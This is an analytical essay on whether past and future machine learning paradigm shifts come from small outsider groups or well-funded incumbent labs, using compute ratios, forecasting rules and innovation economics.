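# Where past machine learning paradigm shifts originated and what that implies

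## What counts as a paradigm shift and as an incumbent

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. The basic method behind most work in the field has changed several times since the 1980s. People in the field call such a change a paradigm shift, and they disagree about whether the next one will come from a small group with little money or from one of the large laboratories that already lead.

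In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalls a scenario that was common a decade or two ago, especially advocated by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. A critic commenting on the post expects a new method to work first at massive scale, so that someone with a big computing cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly supply it with huge amounts of computing power.

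A paradigm shift has four stages: invention, when someone publishes the idea; demonstration, when someone shows that it beats rival methods; adoption, when the best-funded organisations take it up; and scaling, when someone trains it at the largest size available. Different people often carry out these stages, so both sides of the debate can claim the same historical events. For example, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in June 2017, and showed in the same paper that it beat earlier designs at translation. OpenAI adopted it in 2018 for its GPT models and by 2020 had scaled it to GPT-3, then the largest training run for any language model.

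Google therefore gets the credit for the transformer if we count inventions, but OpenAI, a far smaller organisation when it started, gets the credit if we count scaling. The stages can also be years apart. Alexander puts five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and thinks scaling up took most of that time.

### Networks, training and computing power

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. This continues until the last layer produces an answer. A deep network has many layers. The weights start more or less random. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the answer is, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often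 many millions of times.

Most of this work is multiplication and addition that can go on side by side. That suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers first designed for drawing video games. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, which engineers give in operations per second.)

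The estimate for AlexNet in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* shows how the counting goes. AlexNet was an image-recognition network of 2012, and its makers trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations per second. OpenAI assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. As a check, OpenAI also counted the operations directly:

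1.2 million images × 90 passes through them × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image × 2 operations per step × 3

The final 3 accounts for running the network forwards to get an answer and backwards to work out the corrections. The two results differ by less than a tenth. OpenAI reports its figures in petaflop/s-days, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* defines in terms of 10¹⁵ operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

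### What Kuhn meant, and what machine learning means

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, popularized the word "paradigm" in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it in a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a piece of work that later researchers treat as a model, such as Newton's *Principia*. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for judging solutions.

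Kuhn called the routine solving of such puzzles normal science. During this phase, researchers don't question the foundations of their field, and they explain away awkward results if they can. When enough troublesome results accumulate, researchers lose confidence in those foundations, and a revolution follows if a rival set of commitments replaces the old one. Margaret Masterman complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in many different ways, and his 1970 postscript was partly a reply.

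Writers on computing use the term even more loosely. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, gives as examples the move to deep learning in computer vision, prompting large pretrained models, and (arguably) the effect of generative AI on education. Vasant Dhar, in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), openly uses the term in a generic sense, for the theories and methods that a community accepts as guides to inquiry. One of Dhar's shifts is the move in the late 1980s and 1990s from expert systems, whose models people had to specify by hand, to supervised machine learning, in which a program learns the model from curated examples. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to models that write out their reasoning in 2024. Alexander treats novelty as a matter of degree, like how far back two species share an ancestor.

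Cristianini (2014) made a more careful attempt to apply Kuhn to AI, using the contents of the field's longest-running conference series to study the turn towards data-driven methods. For Cristianini, a shift happens when one set of assumptions and values replaces another, and a community conveys these mostly through the success stories it chooses to tell. New success stories bring new goals and expectations. This is Kuhn's narrow sense of a paradigm, which is practical because one can look up which work later researchers copied.

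It remains difficult to decide how finely to divide the field's history into paradigms. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and computational analysis to divide AI research into three eras: symbolic AI until 1987, a period organised around benchmarks (standard tests of accuracy) until 2011, and deep learning from 2012. It argues that deep learning took over because it gained most from large datasets and faster hardware, not because of a major intellectual advance. If that is right, the transformer was normal science within the deep learning paradigm, and much of the credit for the last real shift belongs to those who had the data and hardware.

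A workable definition of a paradigm shift is a change in the basic method that most of the field builds on, as opposed to an improvement within a method. A much coarser definition would leave only two or three events, too few to generalise from, while one as loose as that in the computing papers would admit almost any popular technique. Most of the cases that meet the definition used here fall inside what Koch and Peterson would call a single era.

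### Choosing the cases

Under that definition, a method qualifies if most later leading systems built on it. Eight do:

- Backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to the error and so how to change it.
- Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image.
- Deep networks trained on GPUs, of which AlexNet is the best known.
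- Attention and transformers. Attention lets a network decide which parts of its input matter for each part of its output, and the transformer relies on attention where earlier designs read text word by word.
- Large-scale language pretraining: training one network to predict text in enormous quantities before adapting it to particular tasks. The result is a large language model (LLM).
- Learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer.
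- Diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise from images, so that it can then produce a new image starting from pure noise.
- Reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a language model works through a problem in writing and training rewards it for reaching correct answers.

"Leading systems" has to mean systems that lead in their own domain. Image generators use diffusion but most chatbots do not, and convolutional networks mattered far more to vision than to text.

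The rule leaves out some famous work, such as AlphaGo Zero, an extraordinary result that did not become the common base. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that the first two models to use more than 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, programs for the board game Go that Google's subsidiary DeepMind published in 2017. Both used over ten times as much computing as anything before them. Yet the 81 models in the paper's dataset, which runs to early 2024, include no later game-playing system.

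Adam, a 2014 procedure for deciding how far to move each weight, is harder to classify. Most leading systems since have used it or a close relative, so it meets a literal reading of the definition. The reason to exclude it is that a team can replace Adam without changing the rest of its system, which is roughly what "improvement within a method" means. Some people would classify it differently, and any such list is also chosen with hindsight.

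Epoch AI's *AI Models* database uses a broader rule. It counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised test, received over 1,000 citations, or had historical relevance or significant use. This rule suits the study of trends, but it includes many models that did not change anyone else's methods.

People who agree that something was a paradigm shift may still disagree about when it happened. Histories usually start deep learning in 2012, with AlexNet. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, prefer 2010. They point out that researchers had described the usefulness of GPUs for large models by 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. Dan Cireşan and colleagues then made large gains on a standard test of handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011, and the leading speech-recognition laboratories turned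 to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. The choice of year hardly affects the growth trends that Sevilla and colleagues measure, but it matters a good deal for credit, because moving the demonstration back two years attributes it to a different group.

### Incumbents and outsiders

An incumbent is an organisation that was among the best funded and best equipped in the field at the date in question. An outsider is any other group, typically a university team, a single researcher or a young company. Epoch AI similarly calls a model "frontier" if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the compute needed to qualify rises over time.

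The date matters because a budget that marked out an incumbent in 2017 would not do so now. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the training compute of milestone models doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. They also quote a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero (2017), which used somewhat more than 10²³ FLOP. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 cloud prices, and their dataset includes start-ups that had trained at that scale. By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

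Google was clearly an incumbent in 2017. It owned DeepMind, which had just trained the largest models in the world, and it designed its own AI chips. OpenAI is also clearly an incumbent in 2026, because it is one of the few developers at the frontier.

Whether OpenAI was an incumbent in 2018 is debatable. It was a three-year-old nonprofit, Microsoft had yet to invest, and neither GPT nor GPT-2 reached the 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind had passed in 2017. But it had rich backers and could pay for big experiments. Sevilla and colleagues list OpenAI Five, the system it built in 2018 and 2019 to play the video game Dota 2, among those that could reasonably be classed as either ordinary or large-scale models. OpenAI's classification matters a good deal because its early GPT models are central to language pretraining, so it seems best to run any tally twice, first counting OpenAI as an incumbent and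 then not.

The choice of which stage to count can also decide the answer in advance. Training at the largest size available takes one of the largest budgets, so whoever does the scaling is an incumbent almost by definition. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues counted, companies alone developed 71 and universities alone developed two. Counting only the earliest version of an idea favors outsiders, because someone with a small computer has often tried something similar before. The answer is really in dispute at the stages of invention and demonstration, which are dated separately.

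### A numerical test

Labels such as "incumbent" describe an organisation, and a rich organisation can still do cheap work. A second test measures the work itself:

ratio = training compute of the paper's model ÷ training compute of the largest known run of that year

A ratio near one means only the best-equipped groups could have done the work. A tiny ratio means many others had enough compute to do it. Dividing by the year's largest run also allows comparisons across decades, which raw FLOP do not. The table gives results for two papers, using OpenAI's estimates converted to FLOP. AlphaGo Zero's figure comes from OpenAI's statement that compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet. The table also compares the transformer with Google's 2016 translation system, a closer match in purpose.

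| Paper | Its training compute | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014) | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | VGG, an image network (2014): about 9 × 10¹⁸ | about 1/6 |
| Transformer (2017) | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | Google's translation system (2016): about 7 × 10²¹ | about 1/900 |
| Transformer (2017) | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | AlphaGo Zero (2017): about 1.5 × 10²³ | about 1/20,000 |

These numbers are rough. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three and was less sure of the papers that used less compute, including those on attention and the transformer. VGG is only the largest 2014 run among OpenAI's worked examples, so the true ratio for attention may be lower. The figure for Google's translation system includes a guess about how much more data the production version used. Published estimates also tend to cover only the final training run, not the failed attempts before it, as Sevilla and colleagues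 note of their own dataset. Even with these errors, the transformer used little compute for its time, though how little depends heavily on the comparison. AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, and its paper came out four months after the transformer's.

The attention paper came from a group centred on the University of Montreal and the transformer came from Google, but by this measure the attention paper was more expensive relative to its year. A forecast that the next shift will come from a "small, cheap research group" therefore makes two predictions, and the transformer fits the one about cost but contradicts the one about who will produce the shift.

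## The case that a small group will find the next paradigm

For years Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected powerful AI to come from a small team. He described the scenario in a June 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, transcribed in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. A team much like the would-be AI projects of the time acquires "some new deep insights", combines them with published ones and goes down into a basement to work. It builds a program smart enough to reprogram itself, which then improves very quickly.

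Yudkowsky compared what cognitive science understood with what it didn't, and guessed that only about ten insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality were still missing. He based this partly on the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, by his count at least 90% of it is junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body. He concluded that the brain's design must be fairly simple, less complicated than Windows Vista. Chimpanzees also have almost the same brain areas as people, after only five million years of separate evolution, yet they do no science, so a modest change in design seems to have made an enormous difference.

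Hanson thought the power of a mind lies mostly in its content. A better-planned city in the desert wouldn't empty New York, because a city depends on the people already there and the particular things they do. An AI in a basement, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, would likewise start far behind a world full of accumulated knowledge. Hanson also pointed out that farming and industry spread partly by copying, so the places that started first gained only a modest lead. He still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad someone was working on it.

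*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013, says Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power. He expected algorithms to matter far more, and estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But most of the progress from 2012 to 2020 came with steep growth in computing. He also expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them, which would have protected a small team's lead. Instead, the field largely settled on one design, the transformer, and improvements spread easily. The review does credit Yudkowsky for dismissing Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising.

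These conclusions all concern methods that worked up to the early 2020s. Someone who thinks the field is spending heavily on the wrong approach can accept them all and still expect a small team to find a better one.

### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes holds roughly that view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that LLMs will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever further training they get. He says he won't argue for this belief in the post. The rest of his case depends on it, because if LLMs reach superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in essentially every field), it hardly matters who finds the method after them.

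Byrnes argues that a better method exists. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to running a company. Even if he is wrong about this, the instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do, but none has yielded a simulation that does anything very useful, so no one has found the algorithm yet.

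Some commenters on the post aren't convinced that the brain works so differently from existing machine learning. One cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter lists rival network designs, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, that match transformers without substantially beating them, and infers that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the whole approach may have that bottleneck, and the brain could still be doing something else. A third, who has modelled the basal ganglia, suspects that the cortex does much the same as a transformer and that LLMs lack the equivalent of the older structures beneath it. If so, the next advance would be an addition to an LLM, and the companies with the best LLMs would have a head start.

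The brain shows that some physical system can learn from far less text than an LLM is trained on, but that doesn't establish how hard the algorithm is to find or who will find it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though the companies spending billions on AI haven't found it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are extreme. But people took a very long time to put wheels on suitcases, and statisticians were confused about causation for decades before Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. His other example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. He writes that billions of dollars might or might not have produced a proof, and that the proof might be simple once someone saw it.

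In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, had failed but had found a related result. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

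The proof supports part of Byrnes's argument. A solution existed for the 167 years that very able people spent looking for it, so a long failure to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But the Riemann hypothesis no longer works as an example of a problem that money might not solve. Companies spent billions on AI, though not on the hypothesis itself, and the AI helped to prove it. The proof also came from inside an incumbent. It counts against another of Byrnes's predictions, that LLMs would remain research aids comparable to programming software. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

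A large laboratory may not be able to find the brain's algorithm in the same way. Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the hypothesis is an exact statement, but nobody can write down the missing algorithm as a conjecture, and the only way to test a candidate is to train it. If Byrnes is right that training will take very little compute, though, these tests will too, and an incumbent could have thousands of AI agents run them.

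### Training on one gaming chip

Byrnes expects that a single consumer graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch. He calls this a guess, based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and leaves the defence of it to another post. He does argue that different methods convert computing into performance at different rates. Older language networks and transformers follow different curves, for example, so nobody can infer from the curves for LLMs how much computing the next method will need. That is a good reason to be uncertain about the amount, but it doesn't favour a low estimate over a high one.

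He also says that the new method would need 1,000 times less training compute than LLMs did in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP

Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed they would finish in 23 days, or in about ten weeks if they did useful work a third of the time. One gaming chip managing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than six years. The one-chip version therefore requires researchers to cut the computation by a factor of well over a thousand.

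The ratio is about 1/5,000 when measured against the largest runs of 2025, which used around 10²⁶ FLOP. The transformer's ratio was 1/900 or 1/20,000, depending on the comparison, so a new method has appeared at similar relative compute before. But the transformer's small run produced only a translator, whereas Byrnes expects the next method's small run to produce something that matches people at everything.

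A start-up could afford the computing many times over even if his figure is much too low. A commenter on the post puts the computing in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, fifteen times his figure, and estimates that it would cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 five years later. Another commenter doubts that arithmetic is the right thing to count, because the brain has a vast number of long-range connections and graphics chips are much slower at moving data than at multiplying it.

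Byrnes infers from the low cost that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train superintelligence once the method is known, which makes him pessimistic about regulation. The inference is sound if the guess about computing is right and the method leaks or someone publishes it. But it concerns who could copy the method, and that group includes the incumbents. Cheap training removes their main advantage but doesn't give outsiders an advantage over them.

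### Zero to thirty person-years

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from a method that looks irrelevant to superintelligence will take "maybe 0–30 person-years" of research, or at most the work of ten people for three years. Byrnes expects this to take between zero and two years of calendar time. The AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, has millions of person-years going into the same stretch.

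The number is another guess, but he gives an argument for it. LLMs imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, keeps them near the level of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into reaching the level of a competent person, and more training, faster chips and extra copies would then take it well beyond that. Before it reached that level, the method would have some enthusiasts and a few niche uses, but almost everyone would ignore it because LLMs did everything better.

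One commenter points out that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. The brain's method may then be a stack of, say, twenty separate inventions. A team that had found eight of them would have something impressive, and would still face years of work on the other twelve. Byrnes replies that a system with pieces missing wouldn't do anything LLMs can't, so nobody would be impressed until the stack was nearly complete. Another commenter compares this to copying a steam engine part by part: engineers developed it through cruder engines that all ran, but someone copying the finished machine may get nothing until the last piece is in. (Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, expect cruder versions to come first, on much bigger computers.)

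Byrnes later used the history of LLMs to support his case. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, once researchers had the transformer and the right settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm made training less than ten times more efficient between 2018 and early 2026. Networks that use only some of their parameters for each word contributed two- or threefold, five other well-known changes less than 1.5-fold together, and everything else perhaps twofold. If researchers get close to a method's limits that quickly, a small team with the right idea wouldn't need many more people to refine it.

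He attaches a big "if" to this, says the analogy isn't strong evidence, and describes himself as far from an expert on the subject. The tally also leaves out better data, longer inputs, work on hardware, human feedback and training for reasoning, much of which he considers very important. Large laboratories spend heavily on these kinds of work. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system wouldn't depend on training data and would need little computing, so much of that work would be unnecessary. That may be right, but it assumes that such a system can exist, which is in dispute.

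Even if every number is right, showing that a small group could find the next paradigm doesn't show that one will. One commenter accepts that AI is nowhere near the limits of efficiency, but objects that only intuition supports the further claim about "a small group few people are tracking". That objection seems fair. Anyone making the claim still has to identify which groups are looking and explain why the large laboratories wouldn't get there first.

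### A candidate from outside the large laboratories

*I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025 about online learning, names a specific group, a small laboratory called Sapient. LLMs are trained on text in random order, and their weights normally stop changing after release, whereas a person keeps learning from one continuous stream of experience. The post lists several projects that try to get closer to human learning and singles out Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model. One part of that network plans slowly while another carries out quick steps, and they repeat this cycle several times before the network produces an answer.

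The model has 27 million weights. Its makers reported excellent results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, after training it on about 1,000 examples and no general text. The post gave roughly 75% odds that by 1 February 2026 this line of work would produce a language model as good as GPT-4 with a tenth or a hundredth of the weights, probably from a smaller laboratory. A prediction market on a similar question stood at 12%, then 9%. It is uncertain whether any model met all the conditions by the deadline. A success would have been hard to interpret, since one commenter expected ordinary LLMs to match GPT-4 at a tenth of the size by 2026 anyway.

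The other comments are mostly sceptical. One reader had yet to see any of the promising new designs beat even a small version of GPT-2 on similar tasks with the same number of weights. Another compared a network that only solves ARC-AGI puzzles to an AlphaZero that only plays Go, which had about as many weights and also played very well. A third read the code and thought the training data probably included material from the test puzzles. Sapient does at least show that small groups are working on alternatives and can attract attention with very little computing power.

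One commenter argued that many of the new designs could compete with transformers if someone invested in them, but that nobody will take the risk while transformers make so much money.

### Why a rich company might not look

Kenneth Arrow made a similar argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from chatbots, and a new method would support a better product worth $12 billion a year. The new product would replace the old one, so the company would gain only $2 billion a year. An outsider with no chatbot revenue would gain the full $12 billion. If development costs the equivalent of $3 billion a year, the outsider would profit from developing the product, but the company would be worse off. Economists call this the replacement effect.

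The effect is strongest for a monopolist that doesn't fear being overtaken. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) how the threat of entry can reverse it. If the company in the example expects its income to fall to $3 billion once someone else has the new method, finding it first is worth $9 billion. The leading AI companies compete hard with one another, so Arrow's argument probably explains less about them than it would about a single dominant firm.

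Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), looked at companies that invested in the next product and failed anyway. They studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The parts changed little from one generation to the next, but the way they had to work together changed a lot. A company organises its teams, and what they pay attention to, around how its current product fits together, so its engineers can miss this kind of change even when they have the new product in front of them. When Canon brought out a new type of aligner, engineers at Kasper, a leading maker of the older type, examined it and judged it a copy of their own machine.

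A laboratory organised around LLMs could make the same mistake with a small, unusual network that solves puzzles. But Canon was a large camera company that was new to that market, so Henderson and Clark's work gives a reason to expect newcomers to win, which is a weaker claim than Byrnes's. The transformer also fits their account poorly, since it rearranged parts that researchers already had but came from Google.

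Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption fits Byrnes's prediction that the next paradigm will develop in obscurity. According to a summary of Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* by NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, a well-run business can't afford to switch to a new approach until it is too late. Newcomers survive for years with a worse technology, often in a niche that the incumbents can't fill, and improve it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks applies this to neural networks, which couldn't compete with the established computer vision methods in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers kept improving them, and they overtook those methods in 2012. Brooks expects some small group of renegades to surprise everyone again.

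Byrnes thinks an early version of the next method might prove useful in robotics, which would be the sort of niche Christensen describes. But Christensen's newcomers improve over years in a market anyone can watch, while Byrnes allows at most two years between obscurity and superintelligence.

There is also some direct evidence on the size of research teams. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by what later work cited:

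D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A paper's score, D, is based on the later works that cite the paper, its references or both. It is the share that cite only the paper minus the share that cite both. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A high score means that people treat the paper as a new starting point. Scores fell steadily as teams grew, and most of the decline remained when the researchers compared work on the same topics and by the same people.

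The score is biased against papers with long reference lists, because later authors have more chances to cite one of the references, which lowers D. An average over 65 million items is also weak evidence about the handful that change a field. More important for this question, Wu, Wang and Evans measured team size but not funding. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, most of them Google employees.

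## The case that large laboratories will find or absorb it

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think the danger from AI is remote because LLMs will never match human abilities and AI therefore needs a new paradigm. He grants the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the danger remote. His argument doesn't depend on the large laboratories having better ideas than anyone else.

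He writes that most such sceptics think the field went wrong when it adopted the transformer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks human-level AI may come from another kind of deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Either method would probably still use neural networks, so it could run on chips the laboratories already own.

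Alexander thinks this would shorten the last stage of the shift, since the laboratories have already done the scaling up that followed the transformer. He thinks a laboratory willing to bet on a method invented in 2030 could quickly train models the size of a human brain. He seems right about hardware, but hardware wasn't the only thing missing when the transformer appeared in 2017. Alexander lists learning from human feedback as a landmark of 2022, alongside chatbots. A new method might also need follow-up inventions, and a data centre can only speed up the search for them.

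He also thinks the laboratories have little reason to switch early. LLMs still turn extra computing into better results, and while they do, the leading companies won't risk much on alternatives. If LLMs stop improving this way, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume at the old rate from wherever LLMs had stalled.

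This argument leaves much of the opposing case intact. If incumbents hold back until scaling fails, as Arrow's replacement effect would also suggest, outsiders may well have written the proposals. One of those proposals also has to work. Mamba and RWKV are the kind of design a laboratory might already have available, but the commenter who listed them thought they only matched the transformer. Alexander's companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), describes a lasting stall. By his account, aircraft went through several generations of engine, the last reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to develop anything faster. AI companies have much stronger reasons to keep going, but they still might not find a better method within months.

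### The Lindy estimate

The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which suggests nine more years before an advance of similar importance. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which suggests sixteen more years before an advance of that size. He then gives the smaller advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years and the larger one a 25% chance within five.

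The arithmetic is short. If a method has lasted *a* years, then:

chance of waiting more than *t* further years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The median wait is *a*, the value of *t* at which the chance of still waiting is one half. At the 25% point that chance is three quarters, so 4*a* = 3*a* + 3*t*, and *t* is *a* ÷ 3. That gives 3 years when *a* is 9 and 5.3 years when *a* is 16. The 75% point is 3*a*, or 27 and 48 years respectively.

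Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how this formula can arise. Suppose a method has a constant but unknown risk *k* of losing its place, and every value from zero to some maximum *K* seems equally likely. For a known *k*, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*kT*). Averaging over the possible values gives (1 − e^(−*KT*)) ÷ *KT*, which gets very close to 1 ÷ *KT* as *T* grows. Dividing this approximation for *a* + *t* years by the one for *a* years gives *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*). A method that has lasted longer is more likely to keep surviving because its record is evidence that *k* is low, even though *k* itself doesn't change with age.

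The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same formula while assuming almost no knowledge. He treated every order of magnitude of lifespan as equally likely and assumed that an observer arrives at a random moment in it. Alexander illustrates this with a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of the cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. Gott tested this reasoning on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range. But the range for the remaining lifespan is very wide, from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it. For the transformer, that is about three months to 351 years.

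The rule works best when age is the only thing anyone knows. As Ord points out, any information about similar cases changes the estimate, and forecasters have some. Alexander's list has a gap of 43 years between the multilayer perceptron, an early layered network, and modern deep learning, then one of seven years before the transformer. He expects the growing number of researchers and help from AI to bring the next shift sooner than the rule predicts, so he treats its estimate as an upper bound.

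Ord's mathematics can accommodate a rising risk. If the risk of replacement grows in proportion to a method's age, and nobody knows how steeply, the long-run formula becomes the square of the original. Ord also describes a mechanism from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which something's robustness drifts up and down at random until it hits a floor. That gives the square root. The results differ a lot:

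| Risk of replacement | Chance of waiting more than *t* years | 25% point (*a* = 9 / 16) | Median (*a* = 9 / 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with age | (*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*))² | 1.4 / 2.5 years | 3.7 / 6.6 years |
| Constant but unknown | *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*) | 3 / 5.3 years | 9 / 16 years |
| Random drift to a floor | √(*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)) | 7 / 12.4 years | 27 / 48 years |

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting the reasoning models of 2024 as the last shift gives a median of two years and a 25th percentile of eight months.

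Alexander relies only lightly on Lindy's Law. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* he says that the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it, and he reserves the rule for cases of "true ignorance". He adds that he doesn't know what the underlying distribution would mean for AI. A new paradigm within five years seems plausible. But the estimate doesn't indicate who will find it, and an advance as important as the transformer might still fall short of human-level AI.

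### Greenblatt's odds for a small team

In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, with less computing power than 32 H100s. The team would have to do this before any larger and better-resourced group created powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back for a sustained period, for example because of regulation. Greenblatt didn't think the figure was very stable, and said he would probably go slightly higher in a real forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

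Byrnes's forecast fits the hardware limit in Greenblatt's scenario, since thirty-two H100s running at full speed would finish the training run Byrnes imagines in about a week. But the scenario allows two weeks for what Byrnes thinks could take up to two years. Greenblatt's 3% is therefore an estimate for something close to Yudkowsky's original story, not for the chance that a small group will invent the next method.

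Greenblatt was more open to a sudden jump in algorithms. He put the chance of a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. Two years of progress was, very roughly, a compute-equivalent gain of 400, meaning the old method would need 400 times as much computing power to match the new one. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility. Such a jump could happen inside a large laboratory. Greenblatt says more computing power, research and automation of research all make a jump more plausible, and the incumbents have plenty of each.

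Greenblatt also counts the AI investment boom as weak evidence against the small-team view. People who expected AI to improve gradually predicted massive investment along the way, whereas the small-team view implied almost nothing about it. He thinks the boom favours the gradual view by about two to one, which would lower someone's confidence in the small-team view from 50% to 33%, or from 90% to 82%.

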